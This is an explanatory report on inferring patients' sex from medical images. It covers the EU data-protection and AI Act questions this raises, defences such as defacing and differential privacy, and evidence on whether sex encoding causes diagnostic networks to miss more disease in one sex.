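Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, set three tests for anonymity: no record is unique, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. Further analysis may still show that data failing a test are anonymous. An inference is specific only if it concerns someone identified or identifiable, so inferring the sex of someone who is neither would not make the data fail the third test. Inferring the sex of a patient whom a colleague can identify probably would, if the result could affect the patient's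 rights or interests.

The draft also weakens an argument by Sharma and colleagues. They say brain scans mostly remain outside the definition of personal data, because matching them with hospital records would usually be illegal and the law disregards illegal means of identification. The EDPB accepts that people generally obey the law, but would drop that assumption where there is evidence of a concrete risk, such as poor enforcement or earlier breaches.

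The EU's AI Act regulates "biometric categorisation", which means using AI to assign people to categories based on their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does and seems to cover a program that infers sex from an identifiable patient's scan. It bans systems that use such data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but it does not ban inferring sex.

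A system that infers sex from scans may count as high-risk under the EU AI Act and so carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", and EU equality law protects sex. But the Act's preamble ties this entry to the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, which do not include sex. A cautious developer would assume the duties apply. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt.

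The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It also extends the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process at the start of July, Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported.

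### Defences

Removing the face, or "defacing", is the usual protection for head scans. *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* describes how the Alzheimer's study that supplied Sharma's data adopted defacing after testing four programs on 183 scans. The effects on brain measurements were small, and the study chose a program that replaces the face with an average one. Programs differ a lot in how well they prevent recognition. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* used face recognition to match defaced brain MRIs with the same patients' original scans, and the AUC ranged from 0.59, close to chance, to 0.94, depending on the program.

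Defacing, which removes the face from a head scan, does little to hide sex. Classifiers given only the brain identified sex with more than 90% accuracy, and defacing doesn't apply to chest X-rays. Defacing also doesn't prevent matching by brain shape. In an earlier test cited by Bajar and colleagues, matching on brain features still re-identified people 66–73% of the time after defacing.

Access agreements rely on the recipient's honesty. *Development of a defacing algorithm* (2025) recommends that archives release head CT scans, defaced or not, only to users who sign an agreement against facial recognition. Such an agreement deters careless users and gives the archive a record of who has the data. The EDPB warns, however, that a contractual ban is not equivalent to a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical measures. A clause against re-identification also wouldn't forbid inferring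 sex.

Noise strong enough to hide sex in the images would probably also hide many signs of disease. In Ebel's size-matched sample, the sexes differed by about 2.9 standard deviations on the classifier's score. To lower accuracy to 65%, the noise would have to reduce that difference to 0.77 standard deviations, which would require adding random variation to the score about 3.6 times as large as the natural variation within each sex. Adding independent noise to each voxel is inefficient, because much of it cancels out when a classifier adds up thousands of voxels.

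Removing only the information about sex would do less damage, but the attempts on chest X-rays described earlier left sex almost fully readable. *Semantics versus Identity* (2025) proposes splitting an image into identity features and medical features, then rebuilding it from the medical features alone. The method is designed to hide the patient's identity, but the medical features could still reveal sex.

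Tables of brain measurements are easier to protect than the scans themselves. After regressing out intracranial volume, Sanchis-Segura's team found that sex could be inferred with 60% accuracy, which amounts to only 0.03 bits of information about each person's sex. The data holder would also have to leave intracranial volume out of the table, and a better classifier might recover more. Regressing out sex itself could add information about sex to the measurements, through the kind of leakage that Hamdan's team found.

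Some hospitals may prefer to share a trained model and keep the scans, but a model can also reveal information about patients. Hellmich (2026) describes attacks on models trained on seven medical datasets, meant to determine whether a given patient's data had been used in training. Most failed, but for some patients the attacker could be almost certain. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training, limits what a model can reveal about any one patient in its training data but makes the model less accurate. Hospitals have not widely adopted it, according to Physics World (2026). It also protects only the people in the training data, so a sex classifier trained this way could still infer the sex of anyone whose scan an attacker already has.

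## Whether sex information makes diagnostic models unfair

Networks can infer sex from medical images, so auditors worry that diagnostic software will use that information and miss more disease in one sex than in the other.

The concern that sex information makes diagnostic models unfair rests on three claims: a patient's sex can be inferred from the image, the diagnostic network's internal features contain that information, and the network's diagnoses depend on it. Each claim needs its own test because evidence for one does not establish the next.

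### Testing whether a diagnosis depends on sex

Training a classifier to infer sex from medical images tests whether the images contain information about sex. Researchers test whether a diagnostic network's features contain this information by training a probe on those features, as they do with foundation models.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the diagnosis depends on sex. Suppose a network has two features, f₁ and f₂, and its diagnostic score is f₁ + f₂. Among equally healthy patients, women average 2 points more than men on f₁ and 2 points less on f₂. A probe can infer sex from f₁ − f₂, which differs by 4 points between the sexes on average. But the differences cancel in f₁ + f₂, so men and women get the same average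 diagnostic score. If women instead averaged 2 points more on both features, a probe could infer sex just as well, but the average diagnostic score would differ by sex.

The team's experiments support the argument. Probes inferred sex with an AUC above 0.90 from a network trained to detect disease in all patients. They also did so from a network trained only on men, which could not have learned that sex predicts disease, and from one trained on everyday photographs, with no X-rays.

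To test whether diagnosis depends on information about sex, the team trained a multitask network to predict disease, sex and race from shared features. If sex helped with diagnosis, the extra labels might have improved it, but the AUC for disease hardly changed. The labels would also add nothing if an ordinary diagnostic network already made full use of sex. The team replies that the multitask network inferred sex much better than a probe of the ordinary network did, by about 0.07 in AUC. This shows that the ordinary network's features held less information about sex, though a network could still use that limited information for diagnosis.

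The team also calculated the main directions in which the features varied between patients. In the multitask network, the sexes differed most along one direction, and healthy and ill patients differed most along another at right angles to it. Men's and women's diagnostic scores did not differ significantly in the ordinary network, but they differed slightly in the multitask network (p = 0.0009 for "no finding", the label for a clear X-ray), so a weak dependence on sex remains possible. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports the same analysis of a large general-purpose X-ray model, in which men and women differed clearly along all four main directions. The result for one network therefore may not hold for another.

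A larger study from 2026, by Kim and colleagues, supports the distinction. Removing the linear signal of sex had almost no effect, while removing the linear signal of heart failure lowered the AUC by 0.018, even though heart failure was harder to infer from the features. With a nonlinear method, removing sex still had only about a fifth of the effect of removing heart failure. These tests used frozen features from one hospital's images, so a network trained end to end on diagnosis could behave differently.

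### When sex becomes a useful shortcut

Kim's team could explain about half of the variation in dependence by how strongly each patient characteristic was associated with each abnormality. Probability theory suggests why. If the visible signs of a disease look the same in both sexes, then:

log odds of disease = log odds for the patient's sex + log strength of the visible signs

Suppose that 50% of the men and 10% of the women in a training set have the disease. The odds of disease are 1 to 1 for men and 1 to 9 for women, so a network that can infer sex will lower its training loss by requiring nine times as much visible evidence to give a woman the same score as a man. This adjustment is correct for the training population, but at a hospital where the disease is equally common in both sexes, the network will miss too many women who have it. The network would have gained nothing from the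 adjustment if the disease had been equally common in both sexes in the training set.

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes a direct test with photoacoustic tomography, which makes images from the sound that tissue emits when it absorbs laser light. The researchers trained networks on datasets in which disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. They concluded that using sex as a shortcut to predict disease causes sex bias, though their test set had only 40 cases.

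### Missed diagnoses at a shared cutoff

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often networks underdiagnosed ill patients by wrongly labelling them "no finding". The networks were trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection separately, and on all three combined. They underdiagnosed women more often than men, except on the NIH collection, where they underdiagnosed men more often. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, which may partly explain the difference.

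In all four cases, the sex with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. The team sees this as evidence of a selective bias, because random errors would have increased both kinds of mistake. But a network that separated ill from healthy patients equally well in both sexes could produce the same pattern if it gave one sex slightly healthier scores. A shared cutoff would then miss more disease in that sex and raise more false alarms in the other. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also locates such differences at the shared cutoff.

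Glocker's team found only small sex gaps in two of the same collections. With a cutoff that missed 20% of ill patients overall, the MIMIC-CXR network missed 21% of ill women and 19% of ill men, and the CheXpert network missed 20% of each group.

The choice of test patients can also create or hide a gap. If the women in a test set are younger or less severely ill than the men, their disease may be harder to see. Glocker's team resampled the test sets so that racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rate of disease, and most of the racial gaps for "no finding" shrank or disappeared. The resampling did not balance men and women, and it opened a gap between them on CheXpert. Before resampling, the network correctly cleared 79% of healthy patients of each sex. Afterward, it cleared 82% of healthy men and 78% of healthy women.

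Even with perfect measurements, two reasonable definitions of fairness can disagree. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,000 men are ill, and that a network gives these patients the all-clear:

| Patients | Ill, given the all-clear | Healthy, given the all-clear | Share of all-clears that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 110 of 500 (22%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 22% |
| Men | 120 of 600 (20%) | 304 of 400 (76%) | 28% |

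Ill women are more likely than ill men to receive a negative result, but a negative result is more likely to be correct for a woman than for a man. Seyyed-Kalantari et al. found the same kind of reversal in their data.

The labels are another source of doubt. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether the software was equally accurate for both sexes. If the radiologists missed more disease in women, a network could learn to do the same, and testing it against those labels would not reveal the error.

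### Training sets short of one sex

A network can also be unfair without inferring anyone's sex. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 chest conditions, using sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. They kept the number of images constant, included equal numbers of male and female cases of each disease, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

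The networks did worse on the sex that was missing from training. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, average performance for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on men as networks trained only on men, and about as well on women as networks trained only on women. The gap probably arises because a network trained only on men has seen no examples of disease behind a breast shadow.

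Later studies show that the sex with less training data does not always get worse results. In *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, Simon, Mikhael and colleagues tested Sybil, a network that predicts lung cancer from a CT scan and was trained mostly on scans of men. On 10,573 scans, its AUC for cancer within one year was 0.89 for both sexes, but its AUC for cancer within six years was 0.87 for women and 0.79 for men. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports that networks that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI can also perform better for women.

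*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better results for men in every collection it examined. The AUC was 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert, and 0.958 and 0.913 on PadChest, a Spanish collection. The paper links the CheXpert gap to the majority of men in that collection. This explanation fits PadChest less well, because just over half of its images are of women (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*). Glocker's network also had the same AUC of 0.87 for both sexes on CheXpert when detecting "no finding", so the gap depends on the network and the task as well as the collection.

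A diagnostic model's performance can differ less between sexes than between age groups or races. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports gaps of 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race on a chest X-ray task. Its measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, also rises when a disease is more common, so some of each gap may reflect how common the disease was in each group.

### Breast tissue and chest drains

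Breast shadows can hide disease in the lower lungs, even from radiologists (*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, 2024). In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested whether this explains why some networks do worse on women.

One study used a single image per patient, since some people in the NIH collection had as many as 184, and trained networks on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women. For pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, the networks did better on men in the NIH collection even after training only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women, a reversal that breast tissue can't easily explain.

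The team also cut off the lower two fifths of every image, a crude test because it removed the lower lungs as well as the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. In a more informative experiment, pneumothorax networks had a large sex gap only when tested on NIH images, whether they had trained on NIH or CheXpert images. The cause therefore seems to lie mainly in the NIH test data. Labelling errors are a possible cause, because the team found signs that many NIH images labelled "no finding" do show disease.

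Chest drains could also explain why the gaps between men and women vary between collections, though Weng's team did not test this. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a tube to let the air out, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in both collections, networks did worse on patients who had pneumothorax but no drain, and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If men with pneumothorax in a collection have drains more often than women with pneumothorax, the men's disease will be easier to detect.

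The consistent advantage for men in the 2025 comparison could be partly due to anatomy. Weng's results rule out anatomy as the main cause of the gaps in these two collections, but it could still contribute to gaps elsewhere.

### Whether stronger encoding goes with larger gaps

Yang's team trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a probe could infer patients' characteristics and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. For sex and pneumothorax, the correlation between the two measures was 0.59. The p-value implies that this correlation was calculated from about 24 networks, so the true value could be from about 0.25 to 0.80. The paper's other highlighted correlations, from 0.71 to 0.82, involve age or race.

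Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlation between encoding and unfairness fits that explanation, but another difference between the networks, such as how long they trained, could have increased both. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a stronger test, in which researchers vary how strongly networks encode a characteristic and check whether fairness changes.

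In a 2026 study of a related question, Askari and Golnari compared three X-ray models and found that those that encoded demographics more strongly also leaked more private information. Within each model, however, how strongly it encoded a patient's demographics did not predict that patient's vulnerability to such leaks. Two properties can therefore be correlated across models without one causing the other, which is another reason for caution.

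Kim's team found that removing information about heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and age lowered overall AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between the sexes or age groups. This weakens the idea that removing information about patient characteristics will generally make a model fairer. The finding does not overturn Yang's result for sex, because Kim's team did not remove sex information in that experiment and compared AUCs instead of rates of missed disease.

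Yang's team also tested methods for closing the gaps. Several worked well on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, with little loss of overall performance. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair on outside data. One network trained on CheXpert labelled nearly equal shares of ill men and women as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, its error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

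On outside data, choosing the networks whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics worked better than choosing those with the smallest gaps between groups on data from the original source. Of the training methods, an adversarial one that removes group information left the smallest average gap across 42 outside comparisons. These averages combine sex with age and race, so the benefit for sex alone may be smaller. Editing the images themselves has had little effect. In *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis*, it narrowed the AUC gap between the sexes only from 0.031 to 0.026.

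### When a model predicts sex by mistake

Sex can also distort predictions unrelated to disease. In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the brain's contribution to muscle strength by predicting grip strength from brain scans. They trained models on 970 people from the Human Connectome Project and tested them on 75 unrelated people. The best model combined four kinds of MRI data and explained 54% of the variation in grip strength.

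Most men in the sample had a stronger grip than most women, so a model could do well by inferring sex and predicting the average for that sex. In the test group, the means were 126.1 for men and 109.0 for women, and the overall standard deviation was 10.4. With almost equal numbers of men and women, the difference between the means accounts for this share of the variation:

((126.1 − 109.0) / 2)² / 10.4² = 68%

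Sex alone would therefore have predicted strength better than the brain scans did. When Weber's team subtracted the average for each sex from both the scans and the strength scores, the share explained fell from 54% to 7.5%.

The team then reversed the test and predicted sex from the scans. Accuracy was 93%, but fell to 69% after the researchers regressed out grip strength. Grip strength alone predicted sex with 95% accuracy. Sex and grip strength are so closely linked that the original model's results can't show which one it detected. This matters for patients because if a disease had weakened a man's grip, a model that relied on sex would still predict the strength of an average man.

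### Training a network to hide a confounder

Subtracting averages works for tables of measurements, but a neural network creates its own features during training. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) used adversarial training, which sets two parts of a network against each other. A feature extractor turns the image into features, a predictor uses them to estimate the outcome, and an adversary uses them to estimate the confounder. The extractor and predictor try to minimise:

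L + λr²

L is the error in predicting the outcome, r is the correlation between the confounder and the adversary's estimate of it, and λ sets the importance of hiding the confounder. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program adjusts the extractor and predictor to reduce L.
2. It freezes the extractor and trains the adversary to increase r².
3. It freezes the adversary and adjusts the extractor to reduce r².

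After many rounds, the adversary should be unable to estimate the confounder. If the confounder and the outcome are linked, this training can also remove information needed to predict the outcome. In one experiment, people with HIV were older than the healthy group, so hiding all signs of age would also have hidden some signs of HIV. The team therefore trained the adversary only on people with the same outcome, in this case the healthy group.

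To check the result, the team discarded the adversary and trained a new one on the finished features. The correlation between estimated and true age was 0.12, compared with 0.95 for an ordinary network. In an age-matched test, the ordinary network recognised 36% of the younger people with HIV, and the network trained against the adversary recognised 63%.

### Puberty and bone age

In its experiment with adolescent brain scans, the team treated sex as the outcome and puberty as the confounder. The ordinary network tended to label girls in early puberty as boys. The table gives balanced accuracy for this network and three adversarial versions.

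| Network | Everyone | Matched for puberty | Earlier puberty | Later puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Adversary trained on everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| Adversary trained on girls | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Adversary trained on boys | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Only the version whose adversary trained on boys clearly reduced the bias. The researchers attribute this to the boys covering the full range of puberty, while few girls were in its early stages. But they compared the three versions on the same data, so the best one's advantage may be partly luck. Training the adversary on a poorly chosen group also made the network worse than having no adversary.

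Sex was the confounder in the hand X-ray experiment, which used images of 12,611 children to estimate bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity. The ordinary network's estimates were off by 13.8 months on average and tended to be higher for girls than for boys. The team trained the adversary on 10,000 boys' and 10,000 girls' images, resampled so that both groups had the same bone ages. The average error fell to 11.2 months and the gap between the sexes narrowed. Without this matching, the adversary did not improve the results in this way.

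Hiding sex improved the estimates even though bone age depends on it, probably because adversarial training taught the network to correct for sex in its early stages and then hide it from the predictor. Girls mature earlier, so the same image might mean a bone age of 11 for a girl and 13 for a boy. A network that ignored sex would estimate about 12 for both, which is too old for the girl. To give boys and girls of the same bone age the same features, the extractor has to adjust for girls' earlier maturation, which requires detecting sex in the image.

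### Removing sex or using it openly

A simpler solution is to tell the network the child's sex. The winner of a 2017 bone-age competition requires it as an input (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2024, *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*). In *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2023) found that its average error was 6.8 months on the competition's validation images and 6.9 months on 1,202 outside images. Both errors are much lower than the adversarial network's 11.2 months, although the two networks had different designs and were tested on different children.

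The winning model used each child's recorded sex, but its errors were still larger for girls than for boys on the validation images. The same was true on the outside images when the researchers compared children of similar age or pubertal stage. The error would have changed the diagnosis in 16% of the outside cases. However, a doctor can see and change a recorded input, for instance for a child whose hormones make the usual standard unsuitable, but can't do this with a cue hidden in the image.

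Where sex affects the risk of a disease, as with breast cancer, Yang's team advises against completely removing information about sex from the network. The network's reliance on sex should match the true effect of sex on risk. This is hard to achieve if local referral or diagnostic habits account for part of the difference between the sexes, because a network trained at one hospital will learn those habits along with the true effect.

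Developers could instead choose a separate cutoff for each sex. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the number of cutoffs grows quickly when developers combine several characteristics, and that small groups provide too little data to set them. These objections are weaker for sex alone, since most hospitals have plenty of patients of both sexes. Their other objection still applies, because if a network separates ill from healthy patients better in one sex, developers using separate cutoffs may be able to equalise both kinds of error only by deliberately making its decisions worse for that sex.

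Equal error rates can also conflict with calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often patients are actually ill. When a disease is more common in one sex, an imperfect network generally can't have equal error rates and be calibrated for both. Yang's team saw this trade-off for "no finding". Networks with smaller error gaps between the sexes tended to have larger calibration gaps (a correlation of −0.73).

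Balancing the training data by sex is the safest first step, because Larrazabal's experiments found no loss for either sex. It can also help other remedies work. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), adding an output that predicted sex reduced bias when the training set was balanced. It failed when 95% of the patients were men, because the training set had too few women for the network to learn the difference between the sexes. But balanced data did not remove the gaps in Weng's study, so developers still have to measure them.

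Hospitals have to make that measurement where they will use the network. Haoran Zhang, a co-author of Yang's paper, told Inside Precision Medicine that hospitals should test outside models on their own data and train their own when they have enough. If a network misses about 20% of cases, a hospital needs roughly 1,400 ill patients of each sex to measure the difference in missed cases to within 3 percentage points. For a rare disease, a single hospital may need years to collect that many, so several hospitals would have to pool their results, which could hide a gap at one of them.
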